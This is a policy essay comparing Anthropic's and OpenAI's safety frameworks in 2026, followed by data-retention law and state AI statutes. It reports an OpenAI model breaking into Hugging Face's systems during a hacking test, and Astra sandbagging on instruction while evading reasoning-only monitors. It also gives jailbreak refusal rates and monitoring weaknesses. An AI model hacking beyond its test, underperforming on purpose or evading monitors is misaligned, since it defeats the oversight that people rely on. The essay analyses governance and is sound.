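METR had already reviewed this part of the August Risk Report with access to the unredacted text. Anthropic's public version put the acceleration below a factor of two. METR calculated from the private figures that it was 1.97, which in Anthropic's example would mean a 76-fold gain instead of an 81-fold one. METR thought the public version understated the acceleration and that it was plausible Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, though most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned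 toward thinking it hadn't. The outside review therefore gave the public information that Anthropic's own report had not, although the policy didn't yet require such a review.

Version 2.2 had a similar threshold for "dramatic acceleration". According to Karnofsky, crossing it would have required security that Anthropic couldn't achieve without a long pause. Under version 3.4, meeting the threshold calls for the security research, logging, testing and reports in Anthropic's own plan.

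It's unclear whether the November finding also triggers the duties for "highly capable" models. A day before the filing, Anthropic wrote in its safety documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it didn't think the model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Because the policy defines "highly capable" model by model, Anthropic could say that the company had met the threshold but none of its models had, and that the duties to delay and to obtain a full outside review didn't yet apply.

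The filing does support one of Karnofsky's predictions. He expected Anthropic to assess risk more honestly once an unfavorable finding no longer forced a pause, and nine months later the company announced such a finding. The new policy may not fully explain this, because a company selling shares also has legal reasons to disclose such findings.

### Was the duty to pause ever a promise?

Karnofsky argues that a rigid promise helps prevent bad decisions only if whoever made it foresaw the future well, and that otherwise it makes it harder to do the right thing. Anthropic's experience mostly supports his argument, because ASL-3 was demanding but achievable, while the higher levels were neither well defined nor achievable.

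Critics worry more about Anthropic's later judgment than about its foresight. They expect a company under commercial pressure to find good reasons for whatever it wants to do, and they think a rigid rule would protect against that, even if it was sometimes clumsy. Karnofsky calls this worry fair, but he thinks rigid rules can also waste the time of people trying to reduce risk and encourage them to satisfy the wording of a rule they consider pointless.

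Karnofsky also thinks that pausing alone would achieve little. Some competitors would see it as an opportunity, and since Anthropic couldn't yet prove that its models were dangerous, the public would think it was raising a false alarm. Several critics reply that Anthropic helps to shape what the public and politicians think. They say that if competition was forcing it to give up a safety measure, it should have called for regulation much more loudly. Karnofsky agrees that the matter can't be left to the companies, but his critics wanted Anthropic to make that the main message of the rewrite.

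People disagree most sharply about what Anthropic had promised. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company like Ulysses tied to the mast. He says they also told him that the policy would change as the company learned more, but not that the pause depended on competitors adopting something similar. He thinks the policy could have stated that condition directly if Anthropic had intended it.

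Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for giving people this impression. But he always regarded the 2023 policy as a first attempt, and he has seen few specific accounts of who promised what to whom, or of who made important plans based on those promises. Another critic says that people chose careers partly because of the promise. An engineer who joined Anthropic for that reason would have a stronger complaint than the general public, because Anthropic's staff would have made the promise to that engineer in person. Nobody seems to have counted how many people chose jobs this way.

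Habryka also objects that a company hasn't committed to pausing if it can change the commitment whenever it likes. In his view, a pause depended on whether Anthropic's leaders thought it was a good idea, since they would otherwise rewrite the policy. Karnofsky answers that the rewrite took a year and a great deal of effort. That makes it hard to change the policy on a whim, but it would not stop determined leaders who had a year, and no one outside the company had the power to block the change.

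Karnofsky considered whether Anthropic should keep the old policy and invoke its escape clause when the time came, but he leaned toward changing the policy before it applied. Keeping it would have left employees with two incompatible plans, and he expected that invoking the clause would alarm nobody and would teach other companies to drop their commitments once they became inconvenient.

Changing the policy early was more candid than waiting until the last moment. But it meant Anthropic never had to choose between keeping its promise to pause and protecting its business, so the old policy provides no evidence of which it would have chosen. The ASL-3 work shows only that Anthropic would keep a safety promise when it considered the burden reasonable.

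Karnofsky makes a good case that version 3 is more workable than the earlier versions, but that doesn't answer Habryka's complaint about them. The opening of version 2.2 described a commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without safeguards. It didn't mention competitors, and a reader could reasonably have taken the commitment literally. Anthropic could have avoided much of the dispute by stating the condition about competitors in the same sentence as the promise.

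### A delay that the policy did not require

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced three voluntary steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). The company had postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. As an experiment, it would wait 14 days after training each model that advanced the frontier before using that model in research to make future models more capable.

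The delay was meant mainly to give staff time to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment. No incident prompted it, according to the essay passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). The policy's appendix probably didn't require the delay either, because Amodei describes a close race in which Anthropic would struggle to show that it was clearly ahead.

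Anthropic slowed down without being required to, three weeks after announcing that it had met its most serious threshold. This counts against the view that only a binding rule could make it stop. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" when competitors are so close, but rejects a general pause in AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable".

The delay gives outsiders little basis for predicting what Anthropic will do next time. Anthropic chose when to pause and for how long, and has not said exactly what standard of security or alignment would be enough to resume. Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks* that the company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January. Under an if-then commitment, the public would have known the test beforehand and could have complained if Anthropic failed it and trained the model anyway.

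The financial cost of the pause is also uncertain. Anthropic had joined the stock market on 19 November after raising $81 billion (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*), and its shares rose on the news of the pause (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). One day's share price is weak evidence, but investors don't seem to have thought the delay would hurt the company badly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, judges Anthropic's wider record as mixed. He says it sometimes does the right thing to its own detriment and sometimes doesn't, and that circumstances sometimes force its decisions in ways that aren't obvious.

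The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modeled how long these steps would delay dangerous capabilities. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports a median of only two to three days from the six-week delay, though the group thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic's researchers can keep running smaller experiments and improving their methods in the meantime, so they would start the large training run later but with better ideas.

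The 14-day wait is an experiment, so Anthropic could end it after one model. It would matter more if Anthropic kept it up, because it would then apply to every new frontier model. The group estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) reports a separate run of the group's model, in which the 14-day wait delays superintelligence by 37 days. The effect is limited because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the offer wholly inadequate.

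These forecasts estimate only when dangerous capabilities would arrive. If Anthropic's engineers used the six weeks to make the weights much harder to steal, the delay could be worthwhile even if it postponed that date by only two days. The next Risk Report is due by about February 2027 and must describe notable changes to the company's safeguards, so it should be the public's first chance to see how Anthropic used the time.

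## How two safety frameworks handled the cyber capabilities of 2026

In 2026, AI models became good enough at breaking into computers to worry both Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic's RSP has no threshold for cyberattacks, so the company had no written rule about when to hold such a model back. OpenAI had one in its Preparedness Framework, a safety framework published in December 2023 that tracks cybersecurity among other dangers.

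### Project Glasswing, a restriction without a threshold

Earlier versions of Anthropic's RSP mentioned cyber operations, but only as a subject to investigate. In version 2.2, Anthropic said it would consult experts and consider phased releases or tiered access for models with advanced cyber abilities. It removed these references in version 3.0, in February 2026.

Two months later, Anthropic did roughly what the deleted passage had suggested. It announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and offered it only to selected partners under a program called Project Glasswing. The partners, which included Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, were to look for flaws in important software before attackers had equally capable models. In the model's system card (the safety document published with a release), Anthropic gave these cyber skills as the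 main reason for the restriction and wrote that the RSP had not required it.

Anthropic was therefore relying on a company's ordinary freedom to decide whom it sells to. This freedom was useful because Anthropic could give the model first to the people who maintain the software, whereas a rule to withhold any dangerous model might have kept it from them too.

But the public had no way to tell when the restriction should end. In June, Anthropic released Fable 5, the version of Mythos 5 with extra safeguards, to everyone. The safeguards may well have justified this, but Anthropic had not committed in the RSP to a cyber safety standard that the safeguards had to meet.

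### What OpenAI promised at each level

OpenAI uses two levels, High and Critical. The table gives the requirements for cybersecurity in the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*.

| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| What the model can do | Remove obstacles to large-scale attacks, for example by automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets | Find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal |
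| Before release | Safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | The same |
| During development | Security controls, and protection against the model's own harmful actions before large-scale internal use | Safeguards must sufficiently minimize the risk even if OpenAI never plans to release the model; OpenAI must halt development until it has specified what those safeguards are |

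When OpenAI wrote the last entry, it could describe a Critical model but not the safeguards such a model would need, so it promised to stop development until it had worked them out. Anthropic had left its ASL-4 safeguards largely undefined for similar reasons.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique from 2025, calls the High threshold for cyber vague and the Critical one extremely high. It points out that AI could help human attackers enormously before it automates anything. It also says that how sure OpenAI must be that its safeguards against misuse work is very unclear. This last objection mattered most in 2026 because OpenAI never quantified "sufficiently minimize".

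An internal group of OpenAI leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, recommends which safeguards a model needs. The company's leadership then decides, and the board can overrule it. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that in July OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026).

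In May 2026, OpenAI added a companion document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how its practices fit new laws. The document also covers cyber offense, but OpenAI said the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" for managing the most serious risks. In August, the company announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, as described in Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI was still rating new models High or Critical in November.

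### The clause about competitors

The April 2025 version also has an escape clause. *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025) reported that OpenAI might loosen its requirements if another developer released a dangerous system without similar protections. It linked the change to growing competitive pressure.

OpenAI summarized the clause's conditions in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). The company must first confirm that the risk has changed. It must also acknowledge the adjustment publicly, judge that the adjustment won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

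If a rival published a model that could break into hospital networks and had no filters, OpenAI could argue that loosening its own filters would add little danger, since criminals could already use the rival's model. This argument gets easier to make as the world gets more dangerous. The last condition would barely restrain OpenAI, because almost any filter is more protective than none. The public acknowledgment would probably restrain it most, because the company would have to defend its decision to customers and governments.

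OpenAI's clause is stricter than the appendix to Anthropic's RSP in one way. OpenAI's requirements stay in force unless it can confirm that a rival has been careless, so it must keep its safeguards when it doesn't know what its rivals are doing. Under Anthropic's appendix, the company can usually go ahead despite the same uncertainty.

OpenAI did not publicly invoke the clause when it released its first Critical model. It said that the model's safeguards met the ordinary standard.

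### From the first warning to release in 27 days

That model was GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI concluded on the night of 6 August 2026 that it could not rule out Critical abilities, and announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It confirmed the rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026) and released the model two days later. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new model aces the benchmarks* (2026) reported that a limited set of organizations got access first and that paying ChatGPT users would follow within days.

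OpenAI had already been slowing down because, earlier that summer, a different unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of its hacking ability. Some of the measures OpenAI took were responses to this incident rather than to the Critical threshold. The company's accounts, chiefly *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), give enough detail to tell most of them apart.

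| What OpenAI did | Reason it gave |
|---|---|
| Paused research runs in which models could execute code or use tools that reached the internet | Hugging Face incident |
| Paused some training for two weeks, including some of Astra's | Mainly the Hugging Face incident |
| Held back a large training run until 28 August | New safety and security requirements, without saying which event led to them |
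| Paused work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security controls | Possible Critical rating |
| Extended monitoring from training and tests to every use of Astra with tools | Possible Critical rating |
| Encrypted saved copies of Astra and restricted access to them | Possible Critical rating |

The threshold forced some expensive changes. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. If the monitors detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they page staff, who are expected to stop the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. On 18 August, a significant number of jobs were still waiting to meet the new security standard.

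It is less clear whether OpenAI kept its promise to halt. The company never described a complete stop to Astra's development, and some training and testing continued under the new controls. OpenAI could argue that "cannot rule out" is not the same as reaching the threshold, and that it had specified the safeguards by the time it confirmed the rating. That reading is reasonable, but someone who took "halt" literally would have expected more than a partial pause. None of OpenAI's announcements about Astra discusses the promise.

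### Was Astra really Critical?

OpenAI's experts tested Astra on widely used, well-defended software. They supervised for safety and checked the results, but gave the model no ideas. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra built a working attack on a browser in 29 hours, but the experts later found that that copy of the browser lacked some of the usual protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to succeed against the official version. It also took control of an operating system within 12 hours.

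The security company Irregular got more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, while OpenAI's previous best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 34. But Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

OpenAI gave the model the higher rating, although it could have called those results inconclusive and kept the High rating, under which it had released GPT-5.6 Sol. The threshold requires success against "many" hardened systems, and OpenAI described only two in any detail.

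This fits Karnofsky's prediction about Anthropic, that a company will assess risk more honestly when an unfavorable finding doesn't force a long pause. When OpenAI confirmed the rating on 1 September, it already considered its safeguards good enough for release. Admitting that Astra was Critical would have been much harder if it had meant shelving the model for a year.

### How OpenAI justified the release

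OpenAI prepared an internal report on Astra's safeguards and published a summary of it. The Safety Advisory Group based its recommendation on the internal report, and OpenAI's leadership determined that the safeguards were sufficient for a public launch. The table gives the main evidence in the summary and the limits OpenAI acknowledged.

| Safeguard | Evidence | Acknowledged limit |
|---|---|---|
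| Training Astra to refuse harmful requests | It refused 91.5% of the requests in a set of cyber jailbreaks (prompts written to get past a model's refusals); GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% | The test measures only one layer of protection |
| Filters on prompts and answers | Four outside companies tried to get past Astra's safeguards and found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria | OpenAI's own searches did find new ones, which it then worked to block |
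| Monitoring for unauthorized actions | The system can pause or end a task | It can miss harmful behavior or act too late, and it doesn't cover one of OpenAI's interfaces |
| Restricting advanced security work | With standard access, Astra completed 2.4% of tasks that involved writing demonstration attacks; with access for vetted defenders, it completed 92% | Someone could take over a vetted user's account |

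None of these safeguards would be enough alone. If an attacker tried eight jailbreaks and each had an independent 8.5% chance of getting past Astra's training, the chance that at least one worked would be about 51%. The filters are meant to catch what gets through, and OpenAI can move a suspicious account to stricter settings or close it.

The monitoring system has a different weakness, because it relies partly on the model's written reasoning, which Astra controls better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, gave both models constraints on their written reasoning. Astra followed them 93% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 48%, according to the OpenAI system card, though the institute did not test whether Astra evades monitors. In one of its own tests, OpenAI told Astra to underperform on purpose and hide this. A monitor that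 saw only the reasoning caught it less than 11% of the time, compared with nearly 100% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In another test, monitors that also saw Astra's actions caught every attack on a decoy system. Breaking into a computer requires visible actions, so the weakness is probably less serious for cyberattacks than for less visible misbehavior.

The threat OpenAI describes also includes misuse spread across sessions and accounts, the problem that led Anthropic to require data retention. To catch it, OpenAI has given its monitors more context for accounts it considers high-risk. But it kept its zero data retention commitments to customers, and some requests lack the identifiers the new monitoring system needs to connect them. OpenAI had also promised to protect the public from severe harm, so it had to judge whether that protection was still good enough without retaining those customers' data.

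Outsiders can't easily check OpenAI's judgment that the safeguards were sufficient. The leaders who made that judgment also had a product to sell. OpenAI sensibly left out of its summary whatever might help an attacker, but this removed some of the evidence a skeptic would most want to see.

OpenAI faced the same decision again in November, when it released GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on the 17th, rates both models Critical for cyber. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's statement that it had applied its "strongest safeguards yet". OpenAI had also found that the models resisted jailbreaks less well in some respects, and compensated by making them refuse more high-risk requests. Mowshowitz thinks this partly fixed the problem and credits OpenAI with reporting it plainly. But "strongest yet" compares the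 safeguards with earlier ones, so a company can truthfully say it at every release while the risk keeps growing, if attacks are becoming more dangerous faster than safeguards improve.

### What the written threshold added

OpenAI's documents show that the threshold led to new safeguards. The company tied the wider monitoring and the stricter controls on Astra to the finding of 7 August. OpenAI also says that it delayed "parts of" Astra's development and release over several weeks, but the documents do not show how long the delay would have been without the Hugging Face incident.

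We can only infer how much of this would have happened without the threshold. OpenAI would surely have tightened its security anyway after one of its models broke into another company, and it was already expanding its monitoring. The threshold probably made the measures broader and quicker. Once staff concluded that Astra might be Critical, nobody needed to persuade each research team that its own work was dangerous enough to pause. Karnofsky described a similar benefit at Anthropic, where the ASL-3 requirement got many teams to cooperate on filters.

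The public warning of 7 August is harder to credit to the framework. OpenAI said it gave the warning because transparency was important, a reason that a company without a threshold could also have given. But "we cannot rule out Critical" was informative because OpenAI had published a definition of Critical. Without that definition, readers would have learned only that the next model was very good at hacking.

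Judgment alone can produce a strong response. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public, though no rule required it to. OpenAI, which had a rule, put its first Critical model on general sale within a month of the warning. This doesn't mean that thresholds make companies less careful, because the two models were different and OpenAI had five more months to learn how to build safeguards. But a threshold with an attached standard can also permit a release. Once OpenAI's leaders decided that the safeguards were sufficient, they had met the framework's condition for release and didn't have to show that a narrower release would have been no safer.

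The written rule is useful mainly because outsiders can check the company's decisions against it. Suppose an attacker uses Astra to shut down a power grid next year. Critics could ask OpenAI why it judged the risk sufficiently minimized and who recommended that judgment, then compare its answer with what it published in September. If the attacker used Fable 5 instead, critics could ask Anthropic whether the release was wise, and they could find some of its reasoning in its Risk Reports. But they couldn't accuse Anthropic of missing a cyber threshold, because it never set one.

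## Laws that hold a developer to its own promises

When an AI developer breaks a published promise, critics can embarrass it, and sometimes a regulator can fine it. Most of the laws that apply let the developer choose what to promise, but penalize it for misleading people or for failing to follow its own published policy.

### Changing a privacy policy after collecting the data

The main US law on broken deletion promises is Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which forbids deceptive or unfair business practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. It is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial harm that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition.

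A provider that promises to delete prompts and secretly keeps them is deceiving its customers. If it changes its policy before keeping them, it may not be deceiving anyone, so the rule against unfairness matters more.

In 2004 the Federal Trade Commission, or FTC, brought its first case over a changed privacy policy. Gateway Learning sold reading products under the name Hooked on Phonics, and its website promised not to sell, rent or loan customers' personal information without their explicit consent. But in April 2003 it began renting out parents' names, addresses and phone numbers, along with their children's age ranges and gender. On 20 June it rewrote the policy to allow this, and until 1 July it kept renting information it had collected under the old policy.

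Gateway's early rentals of parents' details contradicted its policy. Rewriting the policy didn't solve the problem, because the FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order to Aid Public Comment* (2004) treats applying new terms to information already collected as an unfair practice. Parents had given their details under a promise that Gateway then reversed, and they couldn't reasonably have avoided the unwanted mail and sales calls.

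Gateway also ignored its own amendment procedure. It had promised in its policy to announce material changes on the site or by email and let customers opt out (FTC, 2004). Instead, it posted the new text with no sign that anything had changed, and the FTC charged this as a separate deception.

The settlement was stricter than Gateway's procedure. It required the company to get customers' express consent before sharing the old information or applying any future material change to information it already held. Howard Beales, who ran the FTC's consumer protection bureau, said, "You can change the rules but not after the game has been played." Gateway also gave up its profit of $4,608, though the order's 20-year term was probably the heavier burden.

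The case is weaker as a precedent than Beales's remark suggests. Gateway settled without admitting a violation, so no court tested the FTC's theory. When Visa worried that banks might need the same express consent, the FTC (2004) replied that the remedy suited the circumstances of this case and did not reinterpret the financial privacy rules.

Twenty years later the agency applied the same reasoning to AI. In January 2024 the FTC wrote that companies selling access to models must keep their privacy promises to business customers as well as consumers, even if a promise appears only in marketing material. A company also risks breaking the law if it keeps consumer data for a new purpose without clear notice and express consent. In February the FTC warned companies against quietly and retroactively loosening their privacy policies. It cited Gateway and a 2023 case against a genetic testing company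 that had widened the range of third parties it could share customers' data with.

Both posts are guidance, and they say only that such changes "may" be unlawful. But the FTC has made companies delete algorithms they developed with unlawfully obtained data, and losing a model would hurt an AI developer far more than giving up $4,608.

Anthropic's 30-day rule of June 2026 looks fairly safe under this reasoning because it covered new models and future prompts, and zero-data-retention customers had to turn storage on themselves. The unannounced edits that followed are closer to what Gateway did, especially the October wording, which gave Anthropic more freedom to keep data beyond 30 days.

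If Anthropic applied the October wording to prompts it had collected under the June wording, a customer could call the change retroactive. Only about a month of prompts could have been in storage when the wording changed, because Anthropic normally deletes them after 30 days. The customer would also have to show that the difference between the two wordings was material.

A company can avoid most of this trouble by promising very little in the first place. European law makes that harder.

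### European limits on keeping data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts what companies may do with personal data, whether or not they have promised anything. Article 5 requires a company to collect the data for specified purposes and not to use it later for incompatible ones. The company may hold only the data it needs for those purposes, which the GDPR calls data minimisation, and may keep it only as long as it needs it for them. These rules do not protect a prompt that contains no personal data, such as a page of secret source code.

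Suppose a clinic in Lyon uses an AI model to summarize letters about its patients. Under the GDPR, the clinic is the controller, which decides why and how to use the data, and the AI provider is its processor. Article 28 allows the provider to handle the letters only on the clinic's documented instructions, unless EU or national law requires otherwise. When the service ends, the provider must delete or return the letters, whichever the clinic chooses.

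If the provider decides to keep the letters for 30 days to look for hackers, it is using them for its own purpose. Article 28 treats it as a controller for that use, so it needs its own legal justification.

Article 6 of the GDPR permits a company to use personal data for a legitimate interest, its own or someone else's, if the use is necessary and the interests of the people whose data it is don't outweigh that interest. The GDPR's introductory text names network security as a legitimate interest, as long as the processing is "strictly necessary and proportionate", and describes threats such as malicious code and attempts to overload a network. A provider trying to stop a customer from attacking an unrelated hospital would have to rely more on the general test in Article 6.

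Necessity is probably the hardest part to satisfy. In June 2026 a provider could say that it had to hold prompts to detect attacks spread over many requests. By November, OpenAI and Anthropic were both offering systems that scan logs in the customer's own storage, so a regulator could reasonably ask why a provider still needed its own copy. The provider could answer that the newer systems have trouble linking several customers' accounts, and that investigators can't read the prompts to write new detection rules. Both answers are fair, but they are better arguments for keeping some prompts for a limited time than for keeping all prompts from all customers.

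The rules for health data are stricter still. Article 9 forbids companies to process it unless a listed exception applies, and a general legitimate interest isn't one of them. The provider might therefore prefer the clinic to instruct it to store the letters. Turning on retention for a workspace could count as that instruction. But the clinic then has to justify the storage to its patients and the French regulator, even though the provider wanted it.

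The GDPR sets no maximum number of days, but violating its basic principles can bring fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

### The order that stopped OpenAI from deleting chats

A company that wants to keep its deletion promise can also lose the ability to do so. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in late 2023 for using its articles to build their AI systems, and other publishers later sued too. The publishers wanted ChatGPT conversations as evidence that people were using the chatbot to read articles without paying. OpenAI kept deleting chats within 30 days of a user's request.

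In January 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused to order OpenAI to keep every chat. She asked whether it could separate or anonymize the chats that users had asked it to delete. By May OpenAI hadn't said it would do either without an order. On 13 May, in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, Wang (2025) ordered it to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted". The order applied even if a user had requested deletion or a privacy law required it.

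In its objection, OpenAI (2025) argued that the publishers had no evidence for their theory that people who used ChatGPT to get around a paywall were more likely to delete the conversation afterwards. OpenAI had already kept tens of billions of conversations that the publishers could sample. The theory fitted API customers even less well, because they can't pick out individual requests to delete, and a developer building translation software has little reason to read the news through it. Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order on 26 June. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports that he found it a "permissible inference" that some users would delete chats because they might be infringing copyright.

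The order covered ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans and ordinary API customers, according to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025). It did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu or API customers with zero data retention (ZDR). Enterprise customers were exempt because the court said on 27 May that the order excluded them, and another court might decide differently. ZDR customers were better protected because OpenAI had never stored their prompts, so it had nothing to preserve.

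OpenAI's data commitments to API customers had an exception, although the company told the court they were "ironclad". OpenAI promised to remove prompts and answers from its logs after 30 days "unless we are legally required to retain them", so it could obey the court's order to keep them without breaking its promise. Customers who read that clause in 2024 might have imagined a demand for one suspect's account, but few would have expected a copyright suit to suspend deletion for nearly everyone.

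OpenAI's duty to keep new data ended on 26 September 2025, under the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025). OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already set aside, except for requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. It also agreed to keep preserving logs from accounts linked to about 90 websites that the publishers listed.

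The exception for European users came only after OpenAI had spent more than four months preserving chats that it would otherwise have deleted under their privacy rights. A duty to keep data counts as a legal obligation under the GDPR only if it comes from EU or national law, so OpenAI couldn't use the American order as that justification. In its own FAQ, OpenAI answered the question of whether the order violated the GDPR by saying that it had to follow the law and that the demand didn't meet its privacy standards.

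The publishers also wanted to read some ChatGPT conversations. On 5 January 2026 Stein upheld orders for OpenAI to hand over 20 million ChatGPT logs with identifying details removed, as Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) describes. The court rejected OpenAI's offer to search the logs and hand over only conversations involving the publishers, according to the ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*.

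Most of the 20 million conversations are probably irrelevant to the case. In its 2025 objection, OpenAI said the publishers had implicitly conceded that at least 99.994% of the data they wanted preserved was irrelevant to their claims. At that rate, no more than 1,200 of the 20 million would be relevant.

Deleting data can also cause trouble in court. In July 2026 the publishers asked a judge to sanction OpenAI, and a lawyer for the Daily News accused the company of "hiding and destroying evidence" (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026, *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*). The publishers also say OpenAI concealed for two years that it had tools to search for their content (Law360, *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*). The main suit was still waiting for a summary judgment ruling in early November (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against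 New York Times*).

Any provider that stores prompts to catch attackers runs the same risk. Anthropic keeps 30 days of traffic and promises to use it only for safety, but that promise doesn't bind a judge. An order like Wang's would also make the store grow. The order against OpenAI lasted 136 days, so a provider that normally held 30 days of prompts would have held 166 days' worth by the end.

Moving the logs to the customer's servers changes whom a litigant has to ask for them. American courts can order a party to produce material in its "possession, custody, or control". Someone suing Anthropic could argue that the company controls any log its software can read, and Anthropic would reply that it has no right to take a copy. The litigant could also avoid that dispute by subpoenaing the customer.

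### What the new laws require of safety frameworks

Consumer law fits safety frameworks less well. A law firm's article, *Those AI commitments from the tech companies aren't just voluntary*, argues that the FTC could enforce developers' public AI commitments as promises to consumers. That might work against a company that advertised a safety test it never ran. It would be harder if the company had weakened its rules for an internal model, since the FTC would have to connect the change to something consumers had relied on.

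California avoided this difficulty by making the framework itself a legal requirement. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. FPF's *California's SB 53* calls it the first state law specifically about the safety and transparency of frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models. The law's main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

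The main provision, California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework. The framework must describe, among other subjects, how the developer sets capability thresholds, chooses safeguards, protects model weights and manages the risks of using models internally. The statute doesn't set the thresholds or specify how strong the safeguards must be.

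New York's RAISE Act was stricter when legislators passed it in June 2025. It would have forbidden a developer to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December but objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", and she obtained amendments that brought it into line with California's law, as DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains. The amendments removed the ban on risky releases. Hochul signed the final text on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

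The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to do that. Signing it is voluntary, and Anthropic and OpenAI have signed. A developer that doesn't sign must show the European Commission's AI Office that it complies with the Act in another way.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU Code of Practice |
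|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | AI Act duties began in August 2025, the Commission's power to fine in August 2026 |
| What the developer publishes | Its framework, and a report with each new model | Much the same | Summaries where needed to manage the risk; the AI Office gets the full framework and model reports |
| Must it follow its own text? | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it signs |
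| Changing the text | Yearly review; publish material changes, with a justification, within 30 days | Much the same | Yearly review; log what changed and why; send it to the AI Office within five business days |
| Reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

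California's amendment rule lets a developer respond quickly to a new threat, because it can change its framework, act on the new version and publish its reasons up to a month later. Before publishing those reasons, the developer could also lower a standard and release a model that the old framework would not have allowed. Anthropic's RSP is stricter on this point, since Anthropic must publish a new version by the day it takes effect.

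The required justification would still improve on the poorly explained revisions that Zhu found. A Californian developer now breaks the law if it makes a material change without explaining it, though developers can still argue over which changes are material.

SB 53 also forbids a developer to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. The ban covers statements outside the framework, including those in blog posts and interviews.

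The incident rules cover less than a reader might expect. California's list of critical safety incidents includes stolen model weights and loss of control of a model, but only if they cause death or injury. It also includes harm from an actual catastrophe. The remaining category is a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls, if this happens outside a test meant to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. OpenAI's Hugging Face incident, a break-in at another company that injured nobody, doesn't obviously belong in any of these categories.

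The EU Code is a better match because it lists serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks, and allows five days for a first report. New York copied California's categories, so its shorter deadline wouldn't apply to an incident outside them.

### The federal challenge to state laws

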